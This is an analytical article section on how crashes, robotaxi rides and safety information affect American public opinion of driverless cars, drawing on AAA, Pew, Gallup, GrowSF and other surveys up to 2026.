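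## What moves public opinion: crashes, rides and information

Americans trust driverless cars no more than they did in 2018, although robotaxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles since then. But in San Francisco, where people see the cars every day, support has risen sharply. Polls give only a rough idea of how much crashes, rides and safety information contribute to such changes, because pollsters ask different questions and usually survey different people each time.

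### Fear after a crash

AAA, the American motoring organization, regularly asks drivers whether they would trust a fully self-driving vehicle or be afraid to ride in one.

| AAA survey | Drivers who were afraid |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, a month after the Uber crash | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| January 2023 | 68% |
| Early 2024, months after the Cruise crash | 66% |
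| January 2025 | 61% |

The 2017 figures appear in *Consumer Acceptance on the Road to Autonomy* (2018), a set of slides by Averella, an AAA official. AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) attributes the 2018 rise in fear to high-profile crashes. Among millennials, who had been the quickest generation to embrace the technology, the share who were afraid rose from 49 to 64 percent. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive engineering, told Fortune (2018) that "any incident involving an autonomous vehicle is likely to shake consumer trust".

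The Uber crash probably caused much of the 2018 rise in fear of self-driving cars, but that rise only partly reversed a 15-point fall during the previous year. In a later AAA survey, reported in *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, 71 percent of respondents were still afraid. By 2022 the share was lower than before the crash.

The next rise, of 13 points, does not fit Brannon's rule. AAA measured it in January 2023, about nine months before the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* (2023) reports that Brannon had not expected the rise but thought crashes caused by over-reliance on existing vehicle technology might explain it. In the same survey, 22 percent of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without supervision. If Brannon was right, crashes involving driver assistance made people more afraid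 of driverless cars.

Fear of self-driving cars did not rise after the Cruise crash. CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024) reported it at 66 percent, down from 68 percent the year before. Many people the crash might have alarmed may already have been afraid.

AAA's recent surveys cover only about 900 drivers each, so a change of less than about six points could be chance, and the fall in fear from 66 to 61 percent is weak evidence of improvement. Fear has declined since 2018, but trust has also declined. In April 2018, 20 percent of drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle and 7 percent were unsure. By January 2025, InsideEVs reported, 13 percent would trust one and 26 percent were unsure. Many people seem to have moved from fear to uncertainty, though differences in how AAA ran the surveys could account for some of the shift.

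In 2019 BikePGH, a cycling and walking charity, surveyed people in Pittsburgh, where companies had tested AVs since 2016, and asked whether Elaine Herzberg's death had changed their opinion of sharing the road with AVs. Ogungbire and Pulugurtha (2023) analyzed 726 complete responses in *Does non-motorists’ safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change*. About 36 percent said the crash had made their opinion more negative, 61 percent said it had made no difference, and 3 percent said their opinion had improved. Of those whose opinion had worsened, 36 percent felt safe sharing the road with AVs, compared with 77 percent of those whose opinion had not changed.

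People who already disliked AVs may have been more likely to say that the crash had put them off, so the crash may not have caused the whole difference. About half of the respondents belonged to BikePGH, and all respondents had to remember how they had felt a year earlier. But the pattern fits AAA's national figures, in which a death changed the minds of some people but not most.

### National polls in 2025 and 2026

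Other pollsters have asked different questions more recently than AAA. In *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025), Marist Poll asked people how likely they would be to try a service "such as Waymo" if it were available. James, in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, reported a Gallup question about which mix of human-driven and driverless cars would make the roads safest. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reported a Pew Research Center question about comfort. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, asked a similar question in a larger survey run from Arizona State University.

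| Pollster | Date | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marist | July 2025 | 1,542 adults | 45% likely to try a self-driving taxi |
| Gallup | October 2025 | US adults | 19% think roads would be safest with all or mostly driverless cars; 58% say all or mostly human-driven |
| Pew | February 2026 | 5,119 adults | 23% at least somewhat comfortable riding; 71% not |
| Batur and Pendyala | February and March 2026 | 8,567 adults | 25% comfortable riding alone |

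Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap between Marist's 45 percent and Pew's 23. A person can be curious enough to try a robotaxi once without expecting to feel comfortable in it. Marist also named a company and asked people to suppose its service was available to them. A company could truthfully cite the Marist result as evidence that almost half of Americans are open to robotaxis, and a critic could truthfully cite Pew's 71 percent.

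Trends are more reliable when the question stays the same. Gallup asked about the safest mix of cars in both 2018 and 2025. The share choosing only driverless cars fell from 18 to 13 percent, and the share choosing all or mostly human-driven cars rose from 47 to 58 percent. J.D. Power, a market research company, combines seven measures of comfort with fully automated vehicles into a 100-point index. Its April 2026 survey of 2,898 vehicle owners (method described in JD Power, 2026) produced a score of 39, the same as a year earlier and two points higher than in 2023, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Trust of Autonomous Cars Not Automatic* (2026).

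AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on surveys of about 2,000 people a year, who first watched a video explaining the levels of automation. Over the period, drivers became more likely to trust Level 2 systems, which leave a driver in charge, to prevent crashes, and less likely to trust Levels 4 and 5. They also became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis but more comfortable with fully automated trains.

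The foundation's researchers suspect that news coverage of robotaxis passing school buses and driving through police scenes has raised doubts. They did not test this, and trust was already declining before most of those incidents. These surveys all ended before California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, so the effect of that order is unknown.

Because few Americans have been in a robotaxi, confidence could stay flat while Waymo's crash record improved. The share who have ridden in one is hard to measure. Pew found that 5 percent had ridden in a driverless car, and Batur and Pendyala found 7 percent, but Gallup had found 10 percent several months earlier. Some respondents may be counting trips in cars with driver assistance.

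People also object to driverless cars for reasons that better crash statistics cannot address. University of California San Diego researchers analyzed a 2021 Pew survey of 4,631 adults and found that willingness to accept the cars depended partly on fears about jobs and inequality. They told KPBS (2026) that Americans are asking "who benefits and who bears the costs". YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britain the wariest of the eight, with 73 percent of people uneasy. Job losses were the greatest fear there, according to Jervis's *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (2026).

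### San Francisco's change of mind

GrowSF, a San Francisco advocacy group, commissioned polls of the city's voters in September 2023 and July 2025 on whether they supported or opposed "allowing fully autonomous, driverless vehicles" to carry passengers on the city's roads. According to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), support rose from 44 to 67 percent and opposition fell from 51 to 29 percent. The share strongly opposed fell from 35 to 16 percent.

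GrowSF welcomed the result, and a sponsor can choose which polls to publish. But the wording was fairly neutral, and slanted wording would have affected both polls alike, so it could not easily explain a 45-point change. The 2025 poll covered 802 voters by phone and online, in English and Chinese, with a margin of error of 3.5 points.

An independent 2026 poll by the San Francisco Chronicle gave similar results. Of 1,077 registered voters surveyed, 42 percent called self-driving cars "a good thing", 18 percent reacted negatively and 39 percent had mixed feelings, according to the Chronicle's account, republished in Mass Transit. The question was different, so the raw figures are not comparable with GrowSF's, but among people who took a side, 70 percent were favorable in both polls. Support seems to have held up after the December 2025 blackout, when hundreds of Waymo's cars stopped in intersections.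 Self-described progressives were the exception, with 25 percent in favor and 30 percent against.

### Rides, neighbors and the exit of Cruise

GrowSF credits the change to familiarity and to the cars' reliability and safety record. Polls comparing riders with non-riders appear to support this. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 72 percent of people who had ridden in an AV would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 percent of those who had not. Pew found that 40 percent of riders and 5 percent of others would be extremely or very comfortable. J.D. Power's 2024 confidence figures were 76 percent for riders and 20 percent for others, according to ITS Digest's *Most Consumers Have Positive Experience with Robotaxis* (2024).

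These gaps overstate the effect of a ride, because people who dislike the idea of AVs don't ride in them. Batur and Pendyala found that adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those 65 and older, and people with graduate degrees nearly six times as likely as those with some college. Younger and better-educated people are more comfortable with AVs to begin with. J.D. Power itself described riders as "new-tech adopters" (ITS Digest, *Most Consumers Not Embracing Robotaxis*, 2023).

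Even if riding caused the whole 51-point gap in Batur and Pendyala's survey, rides alone would not easily explain the 23-point rise in support in San Francisco. About 45 percent of the city's voters would have had to take their first ride between the two polls, or 90 percent if self-selection accounted for half of the gap. This calculation treats comfort as political support, which is a simplification, but it suggests that many San Franciscans changed their minds without riding, perhaps because they saw the cars behave well or heard about them from friends.

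Asking the same people before and after a ride is a better test of whether rides change opinion than comparing riders with everyone else. The British trial that did this still relied on volunteers. A trial could settle the question by offering free rides to a random half of a group and later questioning everyone in the group, including those who declined.

Living near robotaxis may also make people more favorable to them. In a survey of more than 3,000 consumers that Kothari reported in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, 52 percent of those in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, against 34 percent elsewhere. But Waymo may have chosen cities where people were already receptive. In the Pittsburgh survey, people who had cycled near an AV were no less likely than others to think worse of AVs after Herzberg's death.

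Los Angeles is the strongest counterexample. University of Southern California researchers surveyed 1,280 county residents between February and May 2026, when Waymo had been carrying passengers there for more than a year. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 9 percent considered AVs safe from crashes, the lowest rating of any form of transport in the survey. The researchers could not tell whether people distrusted the technology or the human drivers around it. The county is far larger than Waymo's service area, and only 5 percent of residents had used an autonomous ride service in the previous year, so many respondents may have had little contact with the cars.

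The same residents rated AVs more highly on safety from harassment or crime. About 23 percent considered them safe in this respect, compared with 17 percent for Uber and Lyft, and the difference was larger among women. This complicates GrowSF's finding that 30 percent of supporters gave "safer than human driving" as their reason and another 16 percent said "safer than ride-shares". Some of the second group were probably thinking about harassment or crime by the driver rather than crashes.

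GrowSF's explanations leave out Cruise. GrowSF took its first poll in September 2023, weeks after the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet and a month before the company left the city's streets. Opposition to "driverless vehicles" in 2023 was partly opposition to Cruise, so part of the 45-point change may be a recovery from an unusually bad moment. No poll in between shows whether support jumped when Cruise left or grew slowly as Waymo expanded, and GrowSF did not ask about the companies separately.

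Cruise's exit cannot fully explain the shift in San Francisco. Removing a disliked company ends a grievance but does not by itself create enthusiasm, and the share of voters who strongly supported AVs doubled, from 19 to 38 percent. Good service from Waymo is a more natural explanation for that increase. Both probably contributed, but these polls cannot show how much each did.

### Does information help?

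Brannon expected hands-on experience "coupled with stronger education" to ease people's fears (Insurance Journal, 2019). Companies have acted on the same belief by publishing safety data and running public education campaigns. The evidence that education eases fear is weaker than the evidence that experience does.

Kathryn Robinson-Tay and Wei Peng of Washington State University surveyed 323 American adults about their knowledge of AVs, their trust in the cars' reliability and performance, and how risky they thought the cars were. Washington State University's *Trust, more than knowledge, critical for acceptance of fully autonomous vehicles* reports that knowledge had no significant relationship with perceived risk except through trust. People who knew more saw less risk only to the extent that they also trusted the cars more.

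With only 323 people, the researchers could have missed a weak direct link between knowledge and risk. They also questioned everyone only once, so they cannot show whether knowledge or trust came first, and people who trust the technology may read more about it. But J.D. Power's national surveys show a similar pattern. The share of people who correctly identified full automation rose from 43 to 58 percent, while the confidence index did not change.

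In 2024, 83 percent of J.D. Power's respondents said they would need more safety statistics before trying a fully automated vehicle, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Americans Far From Fully Confident About Fully Automated Cars* (2024). This is a poor guide to whether they would ride if they got the statistics, because asking for more evidence can also be a polite way to refuse. A March 2026 survey of 2,081 Americans, reported in hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, suggests that safety evidence would not persuade everyone. In that survey, 53 percent were unwilling to use robotaxis, and 42 percent would still refuse if the cars were completely safe.

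Showing whether a message works takes an experiment in which researchers give different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers; a survey alone is not enough. Ogungbire and Pulugurtha concluded that positive information could reduce the effect of news like the Tempe crash. They inferred this from the Pittsburgh survey, in which people who expected AVs to reduce injuries also felt safer around them, but nobody in that survey received any information. Shariff and colleagues ran an experiment, but it tried to change people's opinion of their own driving, not of a fleet's safety record. The British surveys about cuts in deaths did not test whether people would believe a company's figure.

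How a company states its results may also affect public opinion. Waymo's "82 percent fewer injury crashes" is a relative reduction. In absolute terms, a five-mile trip has about a 1 in 300,000 chance of involving the car in an injury crash if Waymo's software drives, and about 1 in 53,000 if a person drives in the same places. Both are accurate, but the absolute figures make the benefit look small to someone taking a single ride. Experiments on medical decisions have generally found that people rate a treatment more favorably when they see the relative reduction. The same is probably true of cars, though drivers who think they are much safer than average may discount either figure. A city official concerned with millions of trips has more reason than a passenger to care about the relative figure.

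It is less clear whether admitting limits persuades people better than reassuring them. Robinson-Tay recommends communicating risks as well as benefits, "as honestly as possible", but the survey did not compare candid messages with reassuring ones. Candor might make people less willing to ride at first, even if it raises trust over the years.

The evidence about who should deliver the message is also indirect. Participants in the British government's workshops preferred independent certification to information from manufacturers. In Pittsburgh, people who thought AV companies were competent felt safer around the cars. Both findings suggest that the insurance institute's estimate of 81 percent fewer injury crashes should persuade more people than Waymo's own estimate of 82 percent, but neither study tested how people respond to the same figure from different sources.

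### Proposals

The main proposals for communicating safety come from engineers, psychologists and other researchers who study the industry. Each proposal has some support in what people say they want, but none of the studies behind them shows that following it would raise public trust.

| Proposal | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish each failure with its cause, its fix and whether the fix worked | Expert opinion | About 85% of the Pittsburgh respondents wanted companies to report all safety incidents to the authorities |
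| Promise less | Expert opinion | Experiments on smoke alarms and vaccines, where people reacted strongly to harm from a protective product |
| Report measures that other road users care about | Expert opinion | British workshop participants judged drivers by anticipation and consideration, and seldom by crash rates |
| Allow independent checks | Expert opinion | The same participants said they trusted independent certification most |

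Publishing failures is the proposal that would most clearly hurt the company. If only one company followed Yoshida and Koopman's advice, it would give its critics material, while a competitor that redacted its crash reports would appear to have a better record. Waymo is already in this position relative to Tesla. The proposal would work better as a rule for every operator. A regulator could impose that rule without waiting for evidence about public opinion, because other engineers could learn from the published failures whether or not opinion changed.

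Promising less may lose some supporters at first, since safety was the reason supporters in San Francisco gave most often. A company could narrow its safety claim, for instance by saying that its cars are in far fewer injury crashes on city streets but that the evidence on deaths is not yet conclusive. It could also give people other reasons to ride. Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, analyzed answers from 18,603 drivers in 17 countries. Their intention to use Level 3 cars depended mainly on whether they expected the cars to be useful and enjoyable and whether people important to them would approve. Level 3 cars need a driver to take over on request, so the result may not apply to robotaxis.

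Measures for other road users would include how often a fleet passes stopped school buses, enters closed lanes or delays fire engines, each divided by the number of encounters. Batur and Pendyala found that three in four Americans think communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation, and that people who had ridden in an AV were as likely to think so as people who had not.

Companies could test most of these ideas cheaply. After a recall, for example, a company could show one random group of people a statement that the incidents were isolated and injured nobody, along with the fleet's crash rate. It could show another group the cause, the fix and the date when it would publish the results. With about 1,250 people in each group, researchers could reliably detect a five-point difference in willingness to ride. They should then tell both groups about another failure of the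 same kind and ask again, because a frank explanation may help a company most after the next failure.
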